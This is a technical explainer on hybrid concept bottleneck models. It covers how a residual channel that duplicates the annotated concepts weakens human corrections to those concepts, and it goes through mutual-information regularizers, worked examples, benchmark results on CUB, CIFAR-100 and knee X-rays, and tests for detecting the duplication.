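# Regularizers that keep the residual in a hybrid concept bottleneck model from duplicating its concepts

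## How a residual that copies the concepts weakens corrections

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts human-named properties, called concepts, such as "black wings" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" for an X-ray of a knee. It then computes the label from those predictions alone. If a person notices a wrong concept prediction, they can correct it, and the model recomputes the label.

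A hybrid concept bottleneck model gives the second step an additional input called the residual. The residual is a set of dimensions without names or annotations, which training fills with whatever helps predict the label. It makes up for concepts that nobody annotated, but it may also duplicate the annotated ones. If it does, the label can stay wrong after a person corrects a concept. Several regularizers (extra loss terms or constraints during training) are meant to prevent this duplication.

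### The bottleneck and its corrections

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the two-step design its present form. Each training example has an input x, a label y and a vector c of k true concept values. A concept predictor maps x to predicted concepts c(x), and a label predictor f maps these to a label, so the model predicts f(c(x)). Training uses two losses. The concept loss sums the discrepancy between the predicted c_j(x) and the true c_j over the k concepts, and the label loss measures the discrepancy between f(c(x)) and y.

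Koh and colleagues trained the concept predictor and the label predictor in three ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only at test time. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained concept predictor. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimizing the label loss plus the concept loss weighted by λ. The joint model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network on bird photographs, mislabelling 19.9% of test images against 17.5%, and slightly more accurate on knee X-rays.

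A concept correction, which most papers call an intervention, replaces c_j(x) with c_j at test time and runs the label predictor again. Koh and colleagues used the test set's annotations to simulate a human expert. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Some label predictors take unbounded scores instead of probabilities as input, so there is no obvious number to enter for "true". For these, Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent.

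All of this relies on the concepts being the only path from input to label, which forces the model to use any corrected concept values when it predicts the label.

### Why models have a residual

The single path is also the design's weakness, because the concept set may be incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the input's information about the label. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) states the condition for completeness as I(y; x | c) = 0, where I is mutual information. Under this condition, the input x gives no information about the label y beyond what the concepts c already give. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, notes that the full set of relevant concepts is rarely known in advance, so designers can seldom count on completeness.

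Koh and colleagues had already suggested a direct side channel from input to label as a remedy. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, examined a version with additional unsupervised dimensions beside the named concepts. These dimensions were meant to take up the missing information and keep it out of the named concepts. Sawada and Nakamura added unsupervised concepts in 2022 for a similar reason. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), they attributed the unrelated information in concept predictions to the bottleneck's small size.

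The resulting hybrid model has the form

y = f(c(x), r(x)),

where r(x) is the residual. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, define it as a bottleneck with k supervised and γ unsupervised dimensions, joined into one vector. Other designs differ in detail. In one, the residual has its own small predictor, whose output the model adds to the concept-based prediction. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that the variants all fit one scheme with a concept predictor, a side-channel predictor and a label predictor. "Side channel", "residual" and "sidepath" are names for the same thing.

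The extra dimensions do raise accuracy. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, models with wider bottlenecks, including the hybrid, matched or beat networks trained without concepts. The wider models also outperformed bottlenecks with one number per concept by up to 45 percentage points on a synthetic task with an incomplete set of concepts.

The missing concepts have no annotations, so the residual has to learn from the label loss. That loss falls whenever r(x) contains information that helps predict the label, even if c(x) already contains the same information.

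### Two kinds of leakage

Researchers use the word "leakage" for two faults that need different cures.

Concept scores can contain extra information beyond the concepts themselves. Mahinpei and colleagues tested an extreme case using images of handwritten digits. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", the label was whether the digit is odd or even, and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concepts were therefore always zero and contained no information about the label, so accuracy should have been 50%. The label predictor reached 69%, even though the concept predictor had been trained first, without using the label. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance differs systematically from digit to digit.

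The other fault is duplication, in which the residual encodes concept information again. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) measured this fault in trained models. They call it concept-residual leakage, and they call the fault in the scores intra-concept leakage.

A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows both. They drew three independent random numbers, treated whether each was positive as a concept, and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. One model had supervised slots for the first two concepts and none for the third. It still predicted the label almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The two concept scores must therefore have carried extra information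 about the label. Another model also had one free dimension, enough for the missing concept. Across repeated runs, that dimension did not reliably encode the missing concept, and sometimes it contained information about the two concepts that already had slots.

A correction affects the two faults differently. It overwrites the concept score, which also erases any extra information the score carried. Havasi and colleagues saw label accuracy fall in jointly trained models as they corrected more concepts. But a correction doesn't change a copy of the concept in the residual, which still holds the old, wrong value.

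The subject here is only duplication. Zabounidis and colleagues isolate it by giving the label predictor true concepts during training and blocking the label loss from adjusting the concept predictor, which removes the incentive to encode extra information in the concept scores. The term "leakage" is also used more broadly, which can mislead readers. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts as leakage any label information that the residual carries beyond the concepts, and argues that some of it is benign. Such information is not duplication, because a residual is meant to carry what the concepts lack.

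### A worked example

Take one concept, one residual dimension and a yes-or-no label. The label predictor is linear and computes the score

w_c·c + w_r·r − 2,

where c is the value in the concept slot. A positive score means "yes". Suppose the label is "yes" exactly when the concept is present, and suppose r is a perfect copy of the predicted concept. Before any correction c and r are equal, so the score is (w_c + w_r)·c − 2. Only the sum of the weights matters. Every split with w_c + w_r = 4 gives −2 when the predicted concept is 0 and +2 when it is 1.

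Now suppose the model wrongly predicts 0 for a concept that is present. If a person corrects c to 1 and r stays at 0, the score becomes w_c − 2.

| w_c | w_r | Score before correction (c = 0, r = 0) | Score after correction (c = 1, r = 0) | Label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | +2 | yes (right) |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 | yes (right) |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | undecided |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | no (wrong) |
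| 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 | no (wrong) |

With the split (4, 0), the correction works fully. With (1, 3), it moves the score in the right direction, but not far enough to change the label. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to only 27%. The correction changes the label only if the concept slot holds more than half of the total weight.

The ordinary label loss, computed from predicted concepts, is identical for these models on both the training set and the test set, because they give the same output on every uncorrected input. Gradient descent also leaves the difference between w_c and w_r at its random initial value. The gradient for w_c is proportional to c and the gradient for w_r to r, and since c = r, each step changes both weights by the same amount.

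Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, breaks the tie unhelpfully. Among splits that add up to 4, the penalty is smallest at (2, 2), where the corrected score is exactly on the boundary. The correction gets weaker as the residual gains room for more copies of the concept. With room for three copies, the penalty is smallest when each of the four inputs has a weight of 1, and the corrected score is −1.

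In practice the residual copies a concept imperfectly, but the differences are unlikely to help much when the concept is wrong. In the models of Zabounidis and colleagues, the concepts and the residual share one image network and split only at its last layer, so an image that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel makes it impossible to cleanly correct a single concept, because the channel may be using that concept implicitly. They proposed regularizing the channel or training it against an adversary. Two years later, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested jointly trained hybrid models on bird and celebrity photographs. Corrections had little effect on the hybrids' label accuracy, and after several corrections the hybrids were less accurate than plain bottleneck models that had started out behind them. Deliberately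 wrong corrections also did little damage, as one would expect if the label predictor hardly uses the concept slots.

Some evidence suggests that a residual need not weaken corrections. Havasi and colleagues gave bird models a side channel of 100 binary dimensions and trained them on subsets of the concepts. Corrections were about as effective as in a model with the full set, except when training had included only one or two groups of concepts. Their label predictor received binary concepts and learned from the true values. In terms of the example, its training data could include cases with c = 1 and r = 0, where the loss does depend on the split.

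So a copy in the residual can make corrections fail, but it doesn't always. The split (4, 0) responds fully even though r is a perfect duplicate. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that, in general, responsiveness depends on the label predictor as well as on what the bottleneck contains. A regularizer can therefore either remove the copy from the residual or shift the label predictor's weight to the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps some dependence between the concepts and the residual instead of aiming for independence, and lets each correction update the residual too.

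### The benchmark tasks

Most of the comparisons between regularizers use three image datasets.

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Zabounidis and colleagues use the superclass as the concept and the class as the label. This concept set is incomplete by construction because each superclass leaves five possible classes. Guessing among those five is right 20% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among all 100. The residual has to supply the information that distinguishes classes within a superclass.

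CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. The attributes were labelled by crowdworkers who were not bird experts and often disagreed. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote, giving every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species have, and kept only the 112 attributes that occur in at least ten species. Researchers treat this cleaned set as complete. It includes some information that a given photograph lacks, such as the colour of a belly that is out of view, so corrections on CUB can add information as well as fix mistakes. Other experiments use incomplete versions. Zabounidis and colleagues train on the raw attributes, and Marcou and colleagues, like Espinosa Zarlenga, cut the cleaned set from 112 concepts to 22.

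OAI, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, has 36,369 knee X-rays. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which measures arthritis severity, here on four levels. The ten concepts are graded findings, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs, that radiologists use to assign the grade. Zabounidis and colleagues consider this set of concepts complete.

When the concept set is complete, the residual has nothing useful to add, so any reliance on it points to duplication. But a regularizer that erased the whole residual would then lose nothing useful, so only the tasks with incomplete concept sets can show whether a regularizer removes useful information along with the copied concepts.

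## Deciding what the residual should contain

A regularizer against duplication needs a definition of duplication. The obvious one, any information in the residual about the concepts, causes problems when a concept is correlated with a feature outside the concept set. Suppose a model for bird photographs has the concept "black wings" but not "black tail". If most birds with black wings also have black tails, a residual that records the tail colour also reveals something about the wings. Some researchers would penalize that overlap and others would keep it. The choice affects accuracy and how the model responds when a person corrects a concept.

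### Mutual information

Mutual information measures the overlap. For two variables A and B with finitely many values it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would if A and B were independent. With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit.

Equivalently, I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B). The entropy H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) measures uncertainty about A and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The conditional version, I(A; B | D), is the information A and B share when D is already known.

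Zabounidis and colleagues prefer mutual information to correlation as a standard because mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. Correlation can be zero even when the variables depend on each other nonlinearly.

### Three aims

The strictest aim, which Zabounidis and colleagues adopt, is for the concepts and residual to be statistically independent, meaning that their mutual information is zero. The label predictor can then get concept information only from the concept slots.

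A looser aim is complementarity, where the residual should supply label information that the concepts lack but may correlate with them. Marcou and colleagues want a residual that is neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them, because their model could not pass concept corrections on to an independent residual.

Debot and Marra aim for low reliance on the residual, which concerns the label predictor more than the residual's content. They replace the residual with a value that does not depend on the input and count how often the predicted label stays the same. They also use this comparison as a training penalty.

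A model can meet one of these aims and miss another. In the earlier example with weights, the model with the split (4, 0) doesn't rely on the residual at all, even though the residual is a perfect copy. An independent residual can still decide most labels if the concepts lack most of the relevant information. Debot and Marra use "disentanglement" to mean separating the residual from the concepts. In an appendix on its limits, they conclude from such cases that disentanglement is neither sufficient nor necessary for low reliance on the residual.

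### A missing factor that correlates with a concept

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference between independence and complementarity. Let C be the known concept "black wings" and U the missing factor "black tail". Each is present in half of all birds, and they are either both present or both absent in 90% of birds. The label equals U, so a model that uses only C gets 90% of labels right.

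The residual could simply store U. Both "yes" and both "no" each have probability 0.45, and each of the two disagreements has probability 0.05. Independent fair variables would give 0.25 everywhere. So

I(U; C) = 2 · 0.45 · log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 · 0.05 · log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

This residual is complementary to the concepts because it adds the missing 0.47 bits about the tail, but it is far from independent of them. A penalty on mutual information between the two would discourage it.

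The residual could instead store Z = U XOR C, which is 1 if wings and tail differ and 0 if they match. Z is 1 for 10% of the birds with black wings and for 10% of the others, so it shares no information with C. Z and C together still determine the tail, because U = Z XOR C.

The label predictor must be nonlinear to recover U from C and Z. For birds without black wings, Z = 1 means a black tail, and for birds with black wings, it means a tail that is not black. No weighted sum of C and Z can separate all four combinations. The best linear rule gets three of them right, for an accuracy of 95%, but ordinary training does not find it. Because the two opposite effects of Z cancel, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when Z has a weight of zero, and accuracy stays at 90%.

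The choice between U and Z also changes how much the label predictor relies on the residual. With Z in the residual, fixing Z at 0 leaves a nonlinear predictor's label unchanged for 90% of birds. With U in the residual, an accurate predictor has to depend on U, and fixing U leaves the label unchanged for only half of the birds.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem in networks that store each labelled factor in its own part of the representation. It proves that if two factors are correlated, independent parts cannot both contain complete information about their factors. In a linear example with a correlation of 0.8, enforcing independence cut the variance the model explained from 91.9% to 69.8%.

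That loss does not carry over directly to hybrid models, because Funke and colleagues read each factor only from its own part, whereas a hybrid's label predictor reads concepts and residual together. In the bird example, Z and C together fully reveal the tail, even though Z alone reveals nothing about it.

As an alternative, Funke and colleagues require independence only after conditioning on a factor's true value. This allows the overlap that comes from correlation in the data and forbids any further overlap. In their linear example the model then explained 90.9% of the variance, both on the training data and on data without the correlation. Applied to the birds, the two criteria disagree about which residual is acceptable:

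| Residual contains | Bits shared with C | Bits shared with C once U is known | Label accuracy, linear predictor | Label accuracy, nonlinear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a copy of C | 1.00 | 0.47 | 90% | 90% |
| U | 0.53 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| U and a copy of C | 1.00 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Z = U XOR C | 0 | 0.47 | 90% | 100% |

The conditional criterion accepts U and rejects both the copies and Z, which is close to what complementarity requires. It needs annotations of U, though, and a hybrid model has a residual because nobody annotated U. A builder can measure the unconditional overlap instead, but that criterion favours Z.

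### Why an independent residual always exists

The XOR encoding is a case of a general result from information theory, the functional representation lemma. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) states that for any random variables X and Y, there is a random variable Z, independent of X, such that Y is a function of X and Z. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (2026) notes that the lemma also holds for continuous variables.

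If X is the concepts and Y is the missing information, the lemma implies that independence never forces a hybrid model to lose information, at least in principle. But Z may be hard to compute from an image, or a simple label predictor may be unable to use it.

Z may also need added randomness. The XOR encoding works without any because wings and tail disagree equally often for both values of C. If 90% of birds with black wings had black tails, but only 30% of the others did, no fixed rule for computing Z from C and U could make Z independent of C and still allow U to be recovered from Z and C. Li and El Gamal's construction solves this with random numbers.

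A yes-or-no factor allows a simpler version. In the original example, let Z be a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the tail be black whenever Z is above 0.9 − 0.8·C. The tail is then black for 10% of birds without black wings and 90% of birds with them, as required. The encoder produces Z by drawing a random number from the range that matches the bird's wings and tail. For a black tail and black wings, that range is 0.1 to 1.

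This rule is linear in C and Z, so even a linear label predictor can recover the tail from a residual that shares no information with C. The failure of linear predictors in the table is specific to the XOR encoding. However, a standard residual is a deterministic function of the image, so it could imitate the random draw only by using irrelevant image detail, and training may not find such a solution.

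### When a correction spoils the residual

The encoder has to know C to compute Z, but at test time it has only its own guess. Suppose a bird has black wings and a black tail, so that C = 1 and U = 1. The model misses the black wings and guesses 0. If its encoder computes Z from that guess, then Z = 1 XOR 0 = 1. The label predictor combines Z with the guess, gets 1 XOR 0 = 1, and correctly concludes that the tail is black. When a person corrects the wings to 1, the residual stays at 1, so the label predictor gets 1 XOR 1 = 0 and wrongly concludes that the tail is not black.

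Training the label predictor on predicted concepts rewards a residual that duplicates the concepts, because the label is then correct even when a predicted concept is wrong. Training it on true concepts rewards an encoder that computes the residual Z from the true concepts C. But at test time the encoder has to infer C from the image, and may make the same mistake as the concept predictor.

The damage from corrections depends on the encoding. If the residual stores U itself, correcting the wings does no harm. With the XOR encoding, correcting a wrong guess always makes the label wrong. With the random draw from the previous section, correcting a wrong guess makes the label wrong in about 9% of cases, because only birds whose wings and tail differ (10% of the total) can be affected, and eight ninths of those end up on the wrong side of the new threshold. All three residuals allow perfect accuracy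 before corrections, so test accuracy would not distinguish them.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the XOR mechanism in a proof. C and U are independent fair coins, the label is C + bU with b > 1, and the residual is the predicted concept XOR U. If the concept prediction is wrong with probability p, correcting the concept raises the mean squared error of the label from p to b²p. With b = 3 and p = 0.1, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The harm grows without limit as b increases, even though the residual is always independent of the predicted concept. The construction can also come arbitrarily close to meeting sufficiency and localization, two formal criteria that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless extra information.

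The proof shows that such harm is possible but gives little indication of how often it occurs. XOR was unnecessary in that construction because U was already independent of C. The bird example is more worrying for anyone planning to use a mutual-information penalty, because wings and tail are correlated, so strict independence rules out the harmless encoding.

Verghese and colleagues drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB, estimated how much label information each set left unexplained, and trained hybrids on each set. When the hybrids were trained without a loss on corrected concepts, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by 0.02 on average. The increase tended to be larger for sets that left more label information unexplained. They suspect that the label predictor learns to rely on particular combinations of concepts and residual, and that correction breaks these combinations by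 changing only the concepts. None of their models had an independence penalty, so the experiment did not test whether such a penalty makes the problem better or worse.

### Linear label predictors

Debot and Marra argue that a simple label predictor may need a residual that is not independent of the concepts, even when the concept set is complete and there is no missing U. In their example, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, is present, so y = c₁ XOR c₂. The concepts determine the label, but a linear label predictor cannot compute it from them. The residual can help by storing two combinations, "c₁ without c₂" and "c₂ without c₁", so that the linear layer only has to check whether either is present.

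Such a residual consists entirely of concept information, so forcing it to be independent of the concepts would remove that information and leave nothing that helps predict the label. If the two concepts are independent of each other and each is present half the time, accuracy could not exceed 75%, because a linear rule gets at most three of the four combinations right.

Keeping the combinations makes the model accurate, but this duplication of the concepts can also stop a correction from working. Suppose both concepts are present, so the label should be "no", but the model misses c₁. The residual then records "c₂ without c₁", and the model outputs "yes". Correcting c₁ doesn't change the label, because the linear layer determines it from the residual.

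A penalty has to compare the residual with the concepts jointly. In the same example, the residual could store c₁ XOR c₂ directly. It would then share no information with c₁ alone or with c₂ alone, but one bit with the pair, so a penalty that checks concepts one at a time would miss the duplication.

Debot and Marra give a second case in their appendix. In Concept Memory Reasoner, the residual selects one of several learned logic rules, which the model then applies to the concepts. If the concepts are complete and the residual is independent of them, the selection cannot depend on anything relevant, and they expect accuracy to collapse because the selection becomes effectively random. That may be too pessimistic, since the model could learn to use its best single rule for every input, though it would still lose any accuracy that came from choosing between rules.

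Debot and Marra argue that this drawback exists but do not measure it. In their closest experiment, models add two handwritten digits, and the concepts are the digits' identities. Although these concepts are complete, models with linear label predictors were accurate only if they relied on the residual, and they became inaccurate when that reliance was penalized. This supports the premise that linear predictors use the residual to make up for their own limits. But an independence penalty might behave differently from this penalty on reliance.

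A linear label predictor is sometimes enough. On CIFAR-100, where the concept is the superclass, the residual could hold a number from 1 to 5 that identifies the class within its superclass. All classes are equally common, so this number is independent of the superclass. A linear layer can give each class one point for the right superclass and one for the right number, so the correct class scores 2 and every other class at most 1. However, correcting the superclass can still lead to the wrong class. If the model misclassifies a whale as a shark, the residual may contain the shark's number among the fish, and correcting the superclass to "aquatic mammals" then selects whichever mammal has that number.

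### What to settle before choosing a regularizer

A builder can check whether the concept set is complete by training a flexible label predictor on the true concepts alone and comparing it with an ordinary image classifier. If the concepts suffice, leaving out the residual is the simplest way to prevent duplication. In experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, plain bottleneck models that received true concepts reached 99% on the cleaned CUB concepts and 96% on OAI, but only 37% on the raw CUB attributes and 20% on CIFAR-100.

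If the known concepts don't suffice, what the residual should contain depends on whether the missing factors correlate with them. Nobody can compute this correlation without annotations for the missing factors, but a builder can annotate a suspected factor on a small sample, or hide each known concept in turn and test how well the others predict it. Marcou and colleagues point out that CUB has strongly dependent attributes, such as breast colour and underparts colour, so an attribute missing from such a set probably correlates with those that remain. If the missing factors are unrelated to the known ones, a residual can store them directly and satisfy both independence and complementarity. If they correlate, strict independence favours encodings that depend on the model's own concept guesses, and the builder should check whether correcting concepts makes right labels wrong.

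If the label predictor is linear, and a small nonlinear network predicts the label from true concepts clearly better than a linear layer does, the predictor will tend to draw concept combinations from the residual. A penalty on duplication would then lower accuracy. A more flexible label predictor could recover that accuracy from the concepts themselves, but people could no longer read each concept's influence from a single weight.

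## Testing a model for duplicated concept information

As the earlier example with weights showed, ordinary test accuracy cannot reveal duplication, so a test has to change what the label predictor receives. Zabounidis and colleagues proposed three such changes: replacing the predicted concepts with true ones, replacing them with another image's concepts, and replacing the residual with an arbitrary one. These tests require held-out images with concept annotations, but the hybrid doesn't need to be retrained. The results mean little on their own, so a tester should also train a plain bottleneck model on the same concepts for comparison.

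The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Zabounidis and colleagues measured for plain bottlenecks and for hybrids trained without any regularizer.

| Dataset | Model | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, cleaned | plain | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| | hybrid | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| OAI | plain | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| | hybrid | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
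| CIFAR-100 | plain | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| | hybrid | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CUB, raw | plain | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| | hybrid | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |

### The tests in order

The first number to record is accuracy without any change. If the concept set is complete, the hybrid and the plain bottleneck should be about equally accurate, and they usually will be whether or not the residual duplicates the concepts. If the hybrid is clearly more accurate with a complete set, that hints at duplication, because the residual can only be making up for mistakes in the predicted concepts. The hybrid should be more accurate when the set is incomplete, or when it is uninformative, meaning that a plain bottleneck predicts labels from it no better than chance. High accuracy in these two cases is not evidence for or against duplication.

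Next, the tester replaces every predicted concept with its true value and leaves the residual unchanged. If the concept set is complete, the hybrid should match the plain bottleneck's accuracy on true concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues treat any shortfall as a sign of duplication. On OAI the shortfall was 18 points. If the set is incomplete, the hybrid should beat the plain bottleneck, but nobody knows by how much. A very small gain from the replacement is suspicious only if the concept predictor makes many mistakes, because otherwise there is little to correct. If the set is uninformative, true concepts should make no difference, so the test provides no evidence.

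The random-concept test replaces each image's concept vector with the whole vector of another image, which keeps the combination of concepts plausible. If the concept set is complete, accuracy should fall to chance, and anything above chance must come from the residual. The hybrid still reached 75% on cleaned CUB. Chance should be measured by running the plain bottleneck through the same test. On OAI, the plain bottleneck scored 39%, while guessing among four equally common grades would give 25%.

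With an incomplete concept set, accuracy should also fall. Zabounidis and colleagues expect it to fall by the amount the concepts contribute if the residual is independent of them, and nearly to chance if the residual is meaningful only in combination with them. A very small fall, as on CIFAR-100, suggests that the residual duplicates the concepts. With an uninformative concept set, accuracy should not fall, because a good label predictor ignores such concepts.

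Zabounidis and colleagues put raw CUB in this last group, in which case the hybrid's 74% accuracy with random concepts would not count against it. But raw CUB doesn't meet their own criterion for the group, because the plain bottleneck reached 47% accuracy on 200 species, where chance is 0.5%. The raw attributes are noisy but still informative, and the true annotations were even worse inputs than the predictions. The random-concept test cannot show whether the hybrid duplicated the concepts or learned to ignore noisy inputs.

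The random-residual test keeps each image's concepts but replaces its residual with another image's. Zeros or noise are a worse choice because the label predictor may respond erratically to values that never occurred in training. With a complete concept set, accuracy should hardly change, but on cleaned CUB it fell from 79% to 4%. With an incomplete set, accuracy should fall to roughly the plain bottleneck's level, because the concept slots are unchanged. A much lower result, such as 2% against the plain bottleneck's 11% on CIFAR-100, suggests that the label predictor was also using concept information from the residual. With an uninformative set, accuracy should fall to chance with or without duplication.

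Both random tests can wrongly indicate duplication when a missing factor correlates with a concept. In the earlier example with wings and tails, a residual that stores the tail colour gives 100% accuracy even with random wings. With another bird's residual, accuracy drops to 50%, well below the 90% that the wings alone allow. Both results look like duplication, but this residual is a problem only for a builder who wants strict independence.

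The last test plots accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. The tester corrects concepts in random order, measures accuracy after each step and averages over several orders. Mutually exclusive attributes, such as the possible wing colours, are best corrected together. If the concept set is complete, the curve should rise to the plain bottleneck's accuracy on true concepts. If the set is incomplete, the curve should end above the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concepts alone, because the residual adds information that the concepts lack. In both cases, a flat curve points to duplication if there were mistakes to correct. If the set is uninformative, the curve is flat with or without duplication.

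Marcou and colleagues trained a model on CUB with 22 concepts, 500 residual dimensions and no loss on corrected concepts. Its label accuracy barely changed as they corrected more of the concepts. When they used the same training with 20 residual dimensions, label accuracy did rise. Concept accuracy improved in much the same way in both models, which rules out a difference in concept prediction as the cause of the difference in label accuracy.

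The curve also shows how many corrections a person would have to make before the label prediction improves, which the test with all true concepts does not show. Some curves dip in the middle because correcting only some of the concepts can make the prediction worse.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) condenses such a curve into one number, intervenability, which is the average label loss before correction minus the average loss after it. The tester chooses which corrections to make. A worse concept predictor can increase intervenability by leaving more to correct, so the comparison is fair only between models with similar concept accuracy.

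### Why a gain from true concepts does not rule out duplication

On CIFAR-100, the hybrid without a regularizer gained 12 points with true concepts but lost only one point with random concepts. On cleaned CUB, it gained 14 and lost 4. The gains suggest that the label predictor depends on the concepts, but the small losses suggest that it doesn't.

The two results can coexist because they concern different images. True concepts can raise accuracy only on images the model got wrong, and random concepts can lower it only on images the model got right. Take the earlier linear label predictor with most of its weight on the residual, so that the score is

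c + 3r − 2,

and a positive score means "yes". Let r be a graded copy of the concept, close to 1 if the concept is clearly present, close to 0 if it is clearly absent, and in between if the image is unclear. The value in the concept slot, c, is the same prediction rounded to 0 or 1. In each row below the concept is present, so "yes" is the right label.

| Image | r | Score with predicted c | Score with changed c | Label after the change |
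|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, c changed from 1 to 0 at random | 1 | +2 | +1 | yes (still right) |
| unclear, c corrected from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 | +0.2 | yes (now right) |
| misleading, c corrected from 0 to 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | no (still wrong) |

The model passes the true-concept test on unclear images, even though three quarters of the weight is on the copy. It fails on confident mistakes, where a person's correction would be most valuable. A tester can check for this by splitting wrong concept predictions by confidence and measuring how much correction helps in each group.

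On cleaned CUB, a gain can also come from attributes that are out of view in the photograph.

Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that testing a model with true concepts alone is not sufficient. In their clearest case, two regularized CUB models both scored 96% with true concepts, but with random concepts one scored 60% and the other 19%.

### Reference values for CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 is useful for calibrating the tests because one can calculate what an ideal hybrid would score. As before, the ideal hybrid's residual would hold only the class's position within its superclass, and its label predictor would combine that position with the superclass without error.

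If the tester substitutes another image's superclass, the new superclass is right by chance in one case out of 20. The position is still right, so accuracy is 5%. (It would be 0% if the tester picked only images from other superclasses.) If the tester instead keeps the true superclass and substitutes another image's residual, the position is right in one case out of five, so accuracy is 20%.

The reference value for a random residual is lower with predicted superclasses. The plain bottleneck got 11% accuracy with predicted superclasses and 20% with true ones, which implies that it predicted the superclass correctly about 55% of the time. The reference value is then 55% of 20%, or 11%. This is probably the right value to compare with the published results, because Zabounidis and colleagues compare accuracy with a random residual to accuracy without any change, which suggests that they kept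 the predicted concepts.

At the other extreme, the residual contains all the information about the class, and the label predictor uses only the residual. Random concepts then don't reduce accuracy, and a random residual reduces it to 1%. The hybrid without a regularizer was very close to this extreme. Random concepts lowered its accuracy by one point, and a random residual lowered it to 2%. A hybrid with a mutual-information penalty was much closer to the ideal, with 8% accuracy under random concepts and 11% under a random residual.

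The ideal model's accuracy without any change also can't exceed the accuracy of its superclass predictions, because a residual that gives only the position can't make up for a wrong superclass. The hybrid's 60% is slightly above 55%, but this is weak evidence of duplication, since the hybrid may have predicted superclasses somewhat better than the plain bottleneck did.

### Measuring the overlap directly

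The tests so far show what the label predictor uses. Others measure what the residual contains, whether or not the predictor uses it.

The test that needs the least computation is cross-correlation, the correlation between each concept and each residual dimension over a set of images. To detect nonlinear dependence as well, Zabounidis and colleagues estimated mutual information with CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, which their mutual-information penalty also uses in training. They froze each finished model and trained an additional network q for five epochs to predict the residual from the concepts. The estimate is the average of log q(r | c) over matching pairs of concepts and residual, minus its average over mismatched pairs. It is zero if the concepts do not help predict the residual. The estimate depends on q, so a badly fitted network can give a misleading value.

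Neither measure has a natural threshold below which corrections are safe, so Zabounidis and colleagues checked how well each one predicts a model's accuracy when it is given the true concepts. For each residual size, they fitted a straight line across their models and reported r², the share of variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Residual dimensions | CIFAR-100, correlation | CIFAR-100, CLUB | CUB, correlation | CUB, CLUB | OAI, correlation | OAI, CLUB |
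|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 64 | – | – | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

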